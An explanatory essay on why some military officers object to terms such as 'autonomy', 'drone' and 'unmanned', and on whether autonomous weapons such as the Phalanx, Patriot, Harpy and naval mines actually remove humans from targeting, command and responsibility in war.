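# Why Some in the Military Object to the Word "Autonomy", and Whether It Means Removing Humans from War

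## What the dispute over the word "autonomy" is about

In military usage, autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a given function by itself, within set limits, once a person has activated it. The function can be as ordinary as holding an aircraft on course or as serious as choosing what to fire at. The Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the word often makes the press and some military leaders think of computers making their own decisions and "taking uncontrolled action".

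The word is still in official use despite the complaint. The Pentagon plans to start up an Autonomous Warfare Command in late 2027, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). Whether such a name describes war accurately depends on what the machines do in an attack and what is left for people to do.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means detecting a possible target with sensors that commanders have pointed at an area of interest. Fixing means identifying it, confirming that it merits an attack and locating it precisely enough to hit. Tracking means watching it continuously. If the crew loses it, they may have to fix it again,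 or even find it again.

Staff choose what to attack in the step that the Air Force calls "target". They check the candidate against the rules of engagement, the law of war and a list of things that nobody may strike. They also estimate the collateral damage, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. This step can take longer than any other. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile and sending the order to the weapon's operator, who attacks. Assessing means determining whether the attack worked and whether to strike again.

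Attacks that staff plan days ahead go through a longer procedure. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law, follows a target through the NATO version. Political leaders first decide which kinds of target are permissible. Staff then move the target from a list of candidates to a list of validated targets, and from there to a prioritised list for the units that will attack. Just before firing, the crew checks that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari concludes that targets are narrowed down gradually, with no single moment of choice. This complicates most definitions of an autonomous weapon, which are based on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it (applying force to it). If selection has many parts, a machine can do some of them while people do the rest.

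Sari argues that people could in principle hand any of these parts to a machine, and they have already handed over several. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses image-recognition software to detect, classify and track objects in video and satellite pictures, which covers much of the finding, fixing and tracking. The software is a decision-support system because it only annotates images for human analysts and does not fire weapons.

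The work is divided differently when a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft too distant to see. The machine does most of the fixing and the last part of the engaging, and the pilot chooses whether to attack. Scharre, who had earlier helped shape Pentagon policy on the subject, describes the sequence in a 2014 essay, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*. A computer identifies the other aircraft, typically from radar data, and the pilot never sees an image of it. Before firing, the pilot weighs the computer's data together with the aircraft's altitude, speed and identification signals. After launch, the missile steers itself and the pilot cannot recall it. In one mode, it launches with no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and homes in on whatever fits its parameters, so the pilot has to make sure that only the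 intended aircraft will be within the seeker's reach at that moment.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, even selects individual targets. Once the crew switches it on, it searches for and detects objects, evaluates threats, tracks and fires at a target, and checks whether it has destroyed it, with no operator input during the engagement. But people decide beforehand what sort of object counts as a target, so Sari argues that selection is never fully automated, and he finds no existing system that automates all of it.

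### Automatic, remotely operated and autonomous systems

An aircraft with nobody on board is not necessarily autonomous, though it is easy to assume so. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) pointed out that the drones then in the headlines had little automation and that a remote human pilot controlled every use of weapons.

In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) define terms to prevent such mix-ups. An automatic system gives a fixed response to a defined trigger. Their examples include the mechanism that sets off a mine and the proximity fuse, which detonates a munition near its target. A person controls a remotely operated system, such as a remotely piloted aircraft or an underwater vehicle on a control link, from a distance and decides where it goes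 and what it attacks. An autonomous system gathers and evaluates information about its surroundings, then selects an action that serves a programmed goal, with nobody directing it at that moment. It may respond in ways that no programmer specified in advance.

One aircraft can be remotely operated, automatic and autonomous at different points in a single flight. For example, a crew at a ground station might fly an armed surveillance aircraft off the runway by hand, which makes it remotely operated. The crew then switches to automatic navigation, and the aircraft follows preset waypoints to the patrol area, where the pilot takes the controls back. If jamming then cuts the link, the software turns the aircraft for home and works out a route around an unforeseen storm. During that stretch the aircraft is autonomous in its navigation, though it has no authority to fire. In 2012 the Defense Science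 Board already listed waypoint navigation, automatic return after a lost link and path planning among proven techniques that the armed forces were not using enough.

Annett and colleagues warn that if commanders are told such an aircraft is autonomous when it needs a remote pilot, they may expect too much of it once the enemy starts jamming. If they are told it is remotely operated when it can select targets, they may underestimate the chance that it will attack without an order. Annett and colleagues recommend specifying which subsystems are automatic, which are remotely controlled and which are autonomous, instead of labelling the whole platform.

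Even careful writers classify some weapons differently because they use different criteria. Annett and colleagues sort machines largely by how flexibly they respond, and they class mines and missile-defence interceptors as automatic. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), considers whether a person intervenes between activation and the use of force. It counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones, because nobody intervenes between a soldier laying the mine and a footstep setting it off. It classes close-in defensive guns of the Phalanx type the same way.

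Scharre and Horowitz had already noticed that people use "autonomous" for both ideas. When the word describes complexity, it refers to the top of a scale. A toaster is automatic, a programmable thermostat is automated, and a thermostat that learns the household's habits is autonomous. When the word describes the relationship between a machine and its human controller, the machine's complexity is irrelevant, and even a toaster can be called autonomous. The fear of uncontrolled action that the Defense Science Board reported is about this relationship. Complexity still matters to that fear because people find it hard to control what they cannot predict, and the ICRC is especially worried about weapons whose learning software can change how they function after activation.

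### Human in, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers usually describe the relationship between human and machine with three phrases about a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre gives the standard definitions, which the table applies to weapons. In the military examples, the function in question is selecting the target.

| Term | What the person can do | Everyday example | Military example |
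|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each engagement | A satnav offers a new route and waits for the driver to accept it | A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it |
| Human on the loop | Can stop an engagement | Cruise control holds the speed until the driver brakes | A Patriot missile-defence battery in its wartime mode fires at incoming threats while a crew watches |
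| Human out of the loop | Can do neither once the system is running | An airbag inflates in a crash | The Israeli Harpy munition searches an area for radars and dives into one |

The terms mean little until someone names the function. In the table's first military example, the pilot is in the loop for selecting the target but out of the loop for the missile's flight after launch. A self-driving car is autonomous in its driving, but the passenger chooses the destination. Scharre calls it "meaningless" to describe a machine as autonomous without specifying the task, and he compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple switch and leave the human out of the loop once they are set, but their tasks are so different that only the mine prompts calls for a treaty.

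A human on the loop also has less control than it may appear. The crew of a Patriot, or of Aegis, the equivalent system on US warships, can shut it down if it malfunctions, but Scharre points out that they may not know it is malfunctioning until it has fired at something it should not have. Armed forces accept that risk because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each shot. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that can operate under this kind of supervision. According to the ICRC, a human operator who can intervene watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time.

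The Harpy is the exception that writers on the subject cite most often. Its users send it to an area where they believe there are enemy radars. It circles there until it detects a signal that meets its criteria, then dives onto the source. Its users know roughly where it will strike and that it will go for a radar, but they don't know which one. Scharre treats this uncertainty as the real difference between the Harpy and a homing missile, since the seekers in the two weapons may work in much the same way. A person still decides to launch the Harpy and where to send it.

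### The disputed argument

The belief that autonomy takes human beings out of war rests on a short chain of reasoning, which people more often assume than spell out:

1. Autonomous means self-governing.
2. A self-governing weapon is not under human control.
3. So autonomous warfare is warfare without humans.

The first line is close to the dictionary definition, and the Defense Science Board used the term "self-governing" in its own definition, though only "within programmed boundaries". Scharre and Horowitz note that some people go further and reserve the word for beings with intelligence and free will. For them, the second line follows almost directly. The second line also has some support in practice, since nobody approves the particular radar that a Harpy destroys.

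People dislike the word "autonomy" for opposite reasons. Some think the description is false. The Defense Science Board held that real systems are quite different from what people imagine, and regretted that this misconception was, in some cases, slowing their adoption. Others fear that the description is true, or soon will be. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC is concerned because sensors and a general profile of the target trigger the strike, so the user cannot decide in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

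An officer could hold either view. In the second part of his essay for Just Security, Scharre wrote that military professionals "know better than anyone" how far decisions to use force depend on context and judgment. Someone with that experience may understand autonomous weapons and still distrust them. Clearer vocabulary would partly address the Board's complaint, but it would do little for the ICRC, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricting all others.

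## Who objected, and what they said

Officers have made both complaints in public, but most of the familiar quotations are about the words "drone" and "unmanned", and refer to aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. Only a few officers have objected to "autonomy" by name, and others accept the word but oppose the weapons. These statements don't show a single military view, because they come from individuals, nearly all of them American, and several contradict one another.

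### From "drone" to "remotely piloted aircraft"

According to Aviation Week's *The Strange History Of The Word ‘Drone’*, the US Navy probably began using "drone" in 1936, when it directed Commander Delmer Fahrney to develop pilotless aeroplanes as targets for gunnery practice. He modelled them on a British target aircraft called the Queen Bee. For about 60 years people in aviation used "drone" for any crewless aircraft that was not a missile, and few seem to have objected, although the word already had unflattering meanings. It has meant a lazy person since 1529 and someone who does dull, repetitive work since 1875, according to a dictionary history reproduced in Language Log's *Drones*.

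The first official alternative, "remotely piloted vehicle", appeared in 1970 in the title of a classified conference organised by the Air Force and RAND, a research institute that advises it. RAND's *Low Cost Tactical RPVs* (1972) confirms that a symposium with that title took place about two years earlier. According to an official RAND history quoted in Aviation Week, the organisers chose the term "to sweeten the bitterness of the idea" that pilots would lose critical missions. The evidence for this motive is one second-hand sentence, though an unusually frank one. In another RAND paper, *Remotely Manned Systems in Tactical Aerial Warfare* (1972), Graham offered pilots much the same reassurance, writing that the task was to let people do their work safely, "not to develop machines to replace man in his best role".

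"Unmanned" and "remotely piloted" did not seem to contradict each other in October 1970, when Air Force Magazine advertised an article on "unmanned remotely piloted aircraft". "Unmanned" later replaced "remotely piloted". Aviation Week first printed "unmanned air vehicle" in 1986, and that phrase and "unmanned aircraft system" dominated into the 2000s. In the mid-1990s some writers tried "uninhabited", to make the point that the aircraft had a human operator elsewhere.

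By 2012 the Air Force had gone back to "remotely piloted". Deptula (2017) explains why in *Consolidating the Revolution*. He is a retired lieutenant general and was the service's first deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The Air Force had intended "system" in "unmanned aerial system" to remind people of everything around the aircraft, but people concluded that the aircraft "operated with total autonomy", which Deptula calls completely untrue. He thinks "drone" gives the same false impression. The word is also technically wrong, because in military usage a drone is still a flying target.

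### The generals against "drone" and "unmanned"

General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, complained about both words to NPR in August 2012, the week he stepped down. "They're not dumb," he said of the aircraft. "Nor are they unmanned, actually." The linguist Arnold Zwicky, who quoted the interview on his blog, thought neither side was wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration's term, "unmanned aircraft", refers to the fact that nobody is on board, while Schwartz's refers to the trained officer who directs the flight. Zwicky was not surprised that Schwartz wanted to stress his officers' work.

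His successor, General Mark Welsh, objected mainly to the word "unmanned". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that this kind of flying is "a heavily manned" enterprise, even if the airmen are "not all sitting on or riding in the airplane". He was enthusiastic about the aircraft and compared their stage of development to the years just after the Wright brothers.

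General Martin Dempsey of the US Army, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the country's highest-ranking officer, said in 2014 that nobody would ever hear him use the word "drone" or the term "unmanned aerial systems". According to Garamone's *Military Uses Remotely Piloted Aircraft Ethically*, a story for the Pentagon's own news service, Dempsey believed that Americans pictured robots "flying around semi-autonomously making their own decisions" and attacking with no responsible person overseeing them. He replied that each aircraft had more than 80 people to operate it, maintain it and analyse what it collects. He did not criticise the word "autonomy", but the picture he wanted to correct is very close to the one that the Defense Science Board had attributed to some military leaders two years earlier.

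Schwartz disliked "drone" because he thought it made the aircraft sound stupid, which fits the word's old meaning of a dull worker. Dempsey and Deptula disliked it for nearly the opposite reason, because they thought it made the aircraft sound too independent. "Remotely piloted" addresses both objections because it draws attention to the pilot.

The accuracy of the new term, "remotely piloted", is less clear. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, accepted it for the Predator and the Reaper, which pilots on the ground flew with stick and rudder. He was less sure about the Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft that mostly flies itself while a person directs it with a keyboard and mouse. Scharre still thought the Air Force was right to resist "unmanned", because the word implies that no person is involved. In his view, people would stay in command of the mission while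 doing fewer tasks by hand. He preferred "uninhabited", though he admitted that he often wrote "unmanned" because everyone else did. Aviation Week's columnist was more critical of the Air Force. He argued that such aircraft usually don't need anyone to literally pilot them from a distance, and that aircraft flown that way crash often. If he is right, "remotely piloted" becomes less accurate as engineers automate more of the flight.

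Some in the Air Force thought the campaign was a waste of effort. Jahara Matisek, a former transport pilot about to teach at the Air Force Academy, wrote in 2017 that the service was losing the argument over "drone". He had searched Google Scholar for each of the competing terms together with the word "military", and "drone" returned many more results than the others, though he conceded that the method was not very scientific. He advised the service to let people say "drone" and to spend its time explaining that human beings fly them.

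The latest dispute is over "uncrewed". The Pentagon used the word in a November 2022 report on China's armed forces, and it spread to NATO, Congress and defence companies, apparently because people wanted a gender-neutral replacement for "unmanned". Zachary Kallenborn, a civilian researcher, objected in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that uncrewed vehicles have crews. The Air Force's own description of the Reaper lists a "basic crew" of a pilot and a sensor operator, so under the new term it would be listing a crew for an uncrewed aircraft. He noted that in Ukraine three or four people typically work together to fly a small attack drone. Welsh had made the same objection to "unmanned". Kallenborn did not want to return to the Air Force's term, because he doubted that it would suit more autonomous machines, or that infantrymen would ever "pilot" a tank. He settled on "drone",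 which is imprecise but which everyone understands.

### Complaints about "autonomy" itself

In July 2012, the Defense Science Board reported that the word "autonomy" troubled military leaders, in a section headed "Misperceptions about Autonomy are Limiting its Adoption". This is the most direct official evidence of their concern, but it is quite thin. The board did not name the leaders, quote them or estimate how many there were, and it wrote only that their concerns were limiting adoption "in some cases". Its task force had finished collecting information in October 2011, so the finding describes attitudes from before the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons.

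The Board replied to these leaders that human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and that the software contains the limits its designers set on what the computer may do. It therefore wanted people to think about how the computer and its operator share the work, instead of thinking of autonomy as something a vehicle has. It also advised the Pentagon to drop its scales of autonomy, partly because they drew attention to the machine alone.

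Coverage at the time emphasized the misperception more than the Board had. Erwin reported in *Expert advice to Pentagon* that the Pentagon was letting "timidity and misconceptions" hold back progress. In *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*, the Federation of American Scientists joked that the Board was not calling for the immediate development of Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But the memo that forwarded the report to the Pentagon's head of acquisition lists the key obstacles as poor design, badly coordinated research and the rush to get systems into combat. It does not mention anyone being put off by the word "autonomy".

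In *Machines Do Not Think!*, published a few months later, Haider (2012) attacked the word directly. He was a serving lieutenant colonel in the German Army at the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Kalkar. He pointed out that engineers and the public mean different things by "autonomous". The engineers' meaning is close to the military one, but it also requires a fully autonomous system to adapt to changing conditions. Most people know only the philosophical sense, which is self-government. Haider cited Immanuel Kant, for whom autonomy was the capacity to decide by a moral law that one has given oneself. Nobody calls a car's satnav autonomous, although it is in the engineers' sense, since it picks a route and changes it when there is a traffic jam.

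Haider did not expect the public to change its understanding of "autonomy", so he wanted engineers to say "automated" instead, and "fully automated" for the most complex systems. He argued that this would also be more accurate, because even a very complex machine follows the rules that people gave it. Haider and the Board largely agreed on the facts, and both held that the machine works within limits that people set. But the Board thought it could explain this to people while keeping the word, and Haider did not.

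Under his proposal, a mine and an aircraft that works out its own route around a storm would both be "automated", and a commander would lose a convenient way to tell them apart. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, the National Defense University authors, instead want the Pentagon to keep "autonomous" and define it strictly, in a standard vocabulary for all the services. Bitterman is a retired Coast Guard commander. The three also argue, as the generals did not, that it becomes hard to hold anybody accountable for a decision if the terminology does not make clear whether an operator or a machine made it.

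Even people promoting autonomy have expected the term to cause trouble. Alexander Kott, the civilian chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, presented the concept of "fully autonomous maneuver" at a conference in September 2018. He called it "an ambitious, heretical terminology", according to Defense News' *Fully autonomous maneuver coming to the battlefields of the future* (2018), because "fully autonomous" covers decision-making as well as movement. This is a single remark from a speaker trying to interest an audience, but it suggests that the phrase could still be contentious six years after the Board's report.

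General Philip Breedlove, formerly NATO's supreme commander in Europe, objected to the term "autonomous weapons" in a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, calling it "really gray" and saying that "there are no truly autonomous weapons". The interviewer described a drone that, once a person sends it out, selects, identifies and attacks targets by itself. Breedlove replied that a human had still chosen the target and the area, taught the machine to recognise the target, and set the logic for what to attack, when and where.

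All of that may be true of a given weapon, but if human design and launch are enough to stop it from being "truly autonomous", nothing that people build could qualify, and the term could not distinguish a Harpy, which finds radars to attack on its own, from a rifle. Breedlove used the word himself a moment later, when he described weapons that kill targets "they autonomously recognize". He also said that people aim Ukraine's more sophisticated sea drones, which then "become autonomous in their attack". So he accepts that a machine can carry out the last steps alone, but he objects that the phrase leaves out the people who took the earlier ones. He told the interviewer that when he speaks to groups who want to limit "killer robots", he takes no side and tries to correct imprecise language.

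### Officers who object to the weapons

General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was one of the most senior US officers to oppose handing lethal decisions to machines. In a talk at the Brookings Institution, reported in Garamone's *Vice Chairman*, he used the term "Terminator Conundrum" for the problem of what to do when a machine that can kill runs on artificial intelligence. In 2016 Selva said that technology which relieves humans of the decision to use violence was "a fairly bright line" that the US military would not cross. Garamone (2017) also quotes him as ruling out weapons that are "wholly and utterly autonomous of human interaction".

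At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 18 July 2017, a senator told Selva that Pentagon policy forbade any machine to take lethal action without a human operator in the loop, and asked what would happen when the policy came up for renewal. The policy actually sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Selva predicted "a raucous debate" inside the Pentagon and said he wanted to keep the restriction. He argued that Americans take their values to war and that the laws of war require their attacks to be proportionate and discriminating. He opposed giving robots control over "whether or not we take a human life". He also mentioned the risk of unleashing robots that nobody knows how to control, though he thought this was a long way off.

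Selva did not object to the word "autonomy". Earlier in the same hearing he had called the potential of artificial intelligence and advanced robotics "very compelling", especially in space and cyberspace, where machines have to respond to each other quickly. He also wanted the Pentagon to study the weapons he opposed to find their weaknesses.

Selva's line is harder to locate than the word "bright" suggests. At Brookings, the moderator pointed out that some sea mines already attack without human approval. Selva answered that humans write the mine's code and specify when it may detonate. Hardly any existing weapon crosses the line if writing the code counts as human involvement, but armed forces crossed it long ago if a person must approve each attack. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, similarly compared the testimony with the Harpy, which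 Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey had bought by then.

The most recent of these objections comes from further down the chain of command. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) starts from Ramos's own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They had been in a firefight for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. One Ranger suffered a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly cost another his eyesight. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

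Ramos grants that decision-support software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he would not let it give the order. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers work out which by reading context and behaviour, while a computer compares pixels with statistical patterns. He limits his objection to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace.

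Ramos's story supports only part of this argument. It shows a human taking responsibility for an error, which a machine cannot do. It does not show that people judge better, because a trained leader with several consistent reports judged wrongly, and no one can say what software would have concluded from them. Ramos also predicts that more data and computing power will not close the gap, which is a risky prediction given how quickly AI has improved.

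Keeping a person involved does not remove every moral worry. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, discusses moral injury, the lasting distress people can suffer after taking part in something that violates their conscience. It suggests that troops who fight in teams with machines may become "enmeshed" with them and so face new kinds of moral exposure.

Deptula rejected "drone" and "unmanned" because they exaggerate the machine's independence, but he does not object to independent machines. He argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons under suitable controls could make the use of force more ethical, and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive. An officer's dislike of the vocabulary is therefore not a reliable sign of what that officer thinks of the weapons.

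### The reasons behind the objections

The table sorts the objections by reason, so some people appear more than once. Haider, for example, thought "autonomous" was inaccurate and alarmed the public, and he also insisted that a human must authorise every use of live ammunition, whatever the system is called.

| Reason | What the objector thinks is wrong | Who has given it | Would a different word help? |
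|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The name misdescribes how the system works | Schwartz, Welsh, Deptula, Haider, Breedlove, Kallenborn | Yes, if it fits better |
| Public image | The name makes people imagine killer robots | Dempsey, Haider | Perhaps, until the new word picks up the same associations |
| Professional standing and staffing | The name belittles or hides the people who do the work | Welsh; the RAND history, of pilots in 1970 | Partly, but it saves no jobs |
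| Operators' trust | The system may not do what its users intend | Commanders and operators, according to the Defense Science Board | No |
| Moral conviction | A machine should not decide to kill | Selva, Haider, Ramos | No |

A new term for a type of aircraft does less to improve its public image when individual models have aggressive names. Haider complained that armed forces give some of their aircraft such names, which makes the public even less likely to accept the aircraft. The Air Force was asking people to say "remotely piloted aircraft" while flying the Predator and the Reaper.

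Officers rarely cite professional standing themselves as a reason for objecting, so most of the evidence for it comes from observers. *What exactly is a drone*, a guide to the terminology for journalists, reports that military pilots hate the word "drone" because they feel that it diminishes their expertise. In 2015, Scharre wrote that some military communities were reluctant to adopt robotic systems because they feared that the machines would replace them. He thought they were mistaken, since firearms, steamships and tanks had changed how people fought without replacing the fighters. But he also wrote that autonomous systems might eliminate some job specialties entirely, so his argument may not reassure people in those specialties.

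Senator James Webb of Virginia warned that the success of remotely piloted aircraft could be "corrosive for the Air Force in terms of manpower issues", according to *Why Word Choice Matters* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine, which is published by an association of Air Force supporters, took him to mean that aircraft without pilots on board need fewer people. It replied that they need at least as many, and that the Air Force had changed its terminology because too many people took "unmanned" literally.

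The available figures support the magazine, at least for those years. Kallenborn cites a 2012 count of at least 171 people supporting a single Reaper patrol. This is not directly comparable to Dempsey's 80, because a continuous patrol takes several aircraft. In 2012 the Board reported that each round-the-clock patrol required 19 analysts just to study what the aircraft collected, and that new wide-area sensors could raise the number to 2,000. But these numbers reflect the technology of the time. The Board promoted autonomy partly because it would save manpower. Deptula stressed how many people the aircraft need, but in the same study he urged the Pentagon to automate landing, data analysis and the control of several aircraft at once. If such automation reduces the number of people needed, objections to "unmanned" based on crew size will weaken.

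The Board discussed operators' distrust separately from the misleading images that the word "autonomy" called up, and gave more evidence for the distrust. Commanders and operators were not confident that autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation, and they had some good reasons. The Pentagon had rushed systems to Iraq and Afghanistan, where troops often first learned to use them in combat. Many of these systems had skipped the formal test process. The Board called much of the technology brittle, meaning that it failed in conditions its designers had not planned for, and associated more autonomous systems with deaths from friendly fire. Its sources included a study of the Patriot missile-defence system.

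The Board recommended new test methods for autonomous functions, training to build trust, and exercises that used what troops had learned in the recent wars. Operators would need all of these whatever the systems were called, because they were worried about how the systems behaved.

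## Does autonomy imply that humans are removed?

The argument that autonomy removes humans from war goes from "self-governing" to "not under human control", then to "warfare without humans". Both "autonomous" and "without humans" are ambiguous. Engineers who call a missile autonomous don't mean what people mean when they call a state autonomous. A war can be "without humans" in at least four ways, and autonomy in choosing targets guarantees only one.

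### Self-government and delegation

A self-governing state makes its own laws, and a self-governing person chooses their own goals. An officer who calls a machine autonomous usually means only that people have delegated a limited task to it.

People who worry about these weapons have drawn the same distinction. In a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz quote at length, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote that human supervisors might be unable to restrain very fast machines. He also warned that "autonomy" can mislead when applied to robots, because it does not mean anything like "free will" or "moral agency".

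Armed forces have been delegating limited tasks to machines for about a century. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked at the Pentagon, give early examples in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). In 1916 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built an "electric dog" that followed a light, and promised that the same principle would guide boats and torpedoes to their targets. In the Second World War the Norden bombsight combined optics, a computer and an autopilot to steer a bomber on the approach to its target, but people had chosen the target and ordered the raid.

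Some researchers reserve the word for machines that do more. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, requires an autonomous system to work out several possible courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world and of itself. It must also cope with situations that nobody anticipated before deployment. He wrote as if such systems did not yet exist. Even such a machine pursues a goal that somebody else gave it, although it comes closer to governing itself as the goal gets vaguer. A machine ordered to destroy the radar at a certain grid reference has little to decide, while one ordered to suppress the air defences of a whole province has to work out what to attack, in what sequence and when to stop.

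*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes how Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, tried to measure how far weapons had moved toward autonomy. She took 284 deployed weapon systems from the five largest arms exporters and recorded which of about 20 capabilities each one had, such as navigation, homing and target identification. She then grouped the capabilities into three indices: self-mobility (moving without help), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high for self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had capabilities for self-determination.

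Her data are ten years old, and she expected armed forces to give newer systems "more things and vaguer tasks". But Horowitz and Kahn still say that software running on a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They write that it is not yet clear how large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, would make autonomous weapons more useful.

The argument therefore has a problem under either meaning of "autonomous". If the word means self-governing as people and states are, it describes few weapons or none, and the conclusion does not apply to any war now being fought. If it means that a machine carries out a delegated task, it describes many weapons, but it does not follow that they are beyond human control, which depends on which task people have delegated and what they can still do about it.

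### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre separates three "dimensions" of autonomy, which help to show where control might be lost:

1. The human's relation to the machine: in, on or out of the loop.
2. The machine's complexity, from a tripwire to software that learns.
3. The function that people have automated, such as steering, identifying a target, selecting it or timing the detonation.

According to Scharre and Horowitz, the three are independent of one another, but people tend to mix them together. For example, a more complex weapon doesn't necessarily give its operator less control, though people easily assume it does. A mine is a very simple weapon, yet nobody approves its detonation or can stop it. A missile might use advanced image recognition only to make sure it hits the particular tank that a soldier chose.

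Which function is autonomous matters just as much. A missile that changes its route to avoid enemy fire has more autonomy than one that flies straight, but its users have probably lost no control that matters to them. Scharre and Horowitz suggested that "self-targeted weapon" and "human-targeted weapon" might cause less confusion than "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", because readers could tell from the names whether the weapon or a person picks the target.

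Whether a person or a weapon picks the target can depend on how the weapon is used. Scharre's example is the sensor fuzed weapon, a US munition used against groups of vehicles. A pilot sees a column of tanks and drops the weapon over them. It scatters submunitions, each of which uses an infrared sensor to find and fire at a hot vehicle below. The pilot doesn't know which submunition will hit which tank but has chosen the column, so Scharre classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. If a pilot dropped the same weapon over an area without knowing what was there, the weapon would be selecting its own targets.

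Scharre and Horowitz go further and argue that automation has given people greater control over force. Before guided weapons, air forces carpet-bombed cities. Guided weapons let them aim at one building, or even one floor of it. This is a good reply to the view that every automated function reduces human control, but it applies only to weapons that people send to a target they have already chosen, not to weapons that search for their own targets.

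### Four kinds of removal

"Warfare without humans" could refer to people's absence from any of these:

- the vehicle or launcher, if nobody is on board or beside it
- the battlefield or the force, if people fight from a safe distance or the armed forces employ fewer of them
- the choice of each target, if no person picks out the particular thing that the weapon hits
- command and responsibility, if no person orders the attack and answers for it

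Armed forces can do any one of these without the others. The Pentagon had 163 unmanned aircraft in 2003 and almost 11,000 in 2013, when they made up 40 per cent of its aircraft, according to Ilachinski. That took a lot of people out of the cockpit, but mainly through remote control rather than autonomy.

Four older weapons show the other combinations. One is the German Zaunkönig, or Wren, a homing torpedo of the Second World War. A submarine crew found an enemy ship and launched the torpedo at it. After running straight for 400 metres, the Wren switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of the ship's propeller. Ilachinski says that this effectively made it the first autonomously guided munition. Scharre and Horowitz count it as a weapon with a human in the loop, since the crew had picked the ship and the torpedo only corrected their aim. Both descriptions are fair,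 because the torpedo steered itself towards a target the crew had selected. However, the crew's choice depended on the intended ship being the only one within range of the microphones when they switched on. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, some Ukrainian drones today can similarly carry on to the target alone if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre.

A naval mine needs no crew once sailors have laid it, and no person picks the ship that sets it off. Scharre and Horowitz still think that people have a kind of control over mines that they would not have over a weapon that roams. The mine stays put, its mechanism is simple enough to predict, and whoever laid it knows where it is, as long as they keep good records and hold the area. They make an exception for encapsulated torpedo mines, such as the PMK-2 used by Russia and China. When a ship passes,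 this kind of mine opens a capsule and releases a torpedo that tracks a nearby target. No person chooses that target, and Scharre and Horowitz say that the mine is in effect selecting and engaging targets on its own.

The Phalanx gun also picks individual targets without an operator's input, but it is mounted on a crewed ship. The Patriot missile-defence system has a crew on site, who can use either a wartime mode that they only supervise or a mode in which a person approves each engagement. Because both crews are close by, they can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails or an enemy hacks it, although that may be too late to prevent the first mistaken shot.

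| Weapon | Removed from the vehicle or launcher? | Removed from the battlefield or the force? | Removed from the choice of each target? | Removed from command and responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | No, a crew launches it from a submarine | No | No, the crew picks the ship | No, the submarine's commander orders the attack |
| Naval mine | Yes, once sailors have laid it | Partly, since nobody has to stay in the area | Yes, whatever ship triggers it is the target | No, a commander orders the minefield and decides where it goes |
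| Phalanx | No, it sits on a crewed ship | No, it protects the people on board | Yes, once the crew switches it on, though they can shut it down | No, the ship's officers decide when to switch it on |
| Patriot | No, its crew is on site | No, it protects people on the ground | Only in the wartime mode, and the crew can still halt it | No, people choose the mode and set the criteria |

A Patriot crew can change a setting so that they no longer choose each target, but they remain at their stations. Phalanx and Patriot do more of their own target selection than the torpedo does, and armed forces gave them that capacity to protect people on the battlefield, so it would be odd to describe either as taking humans out of war.

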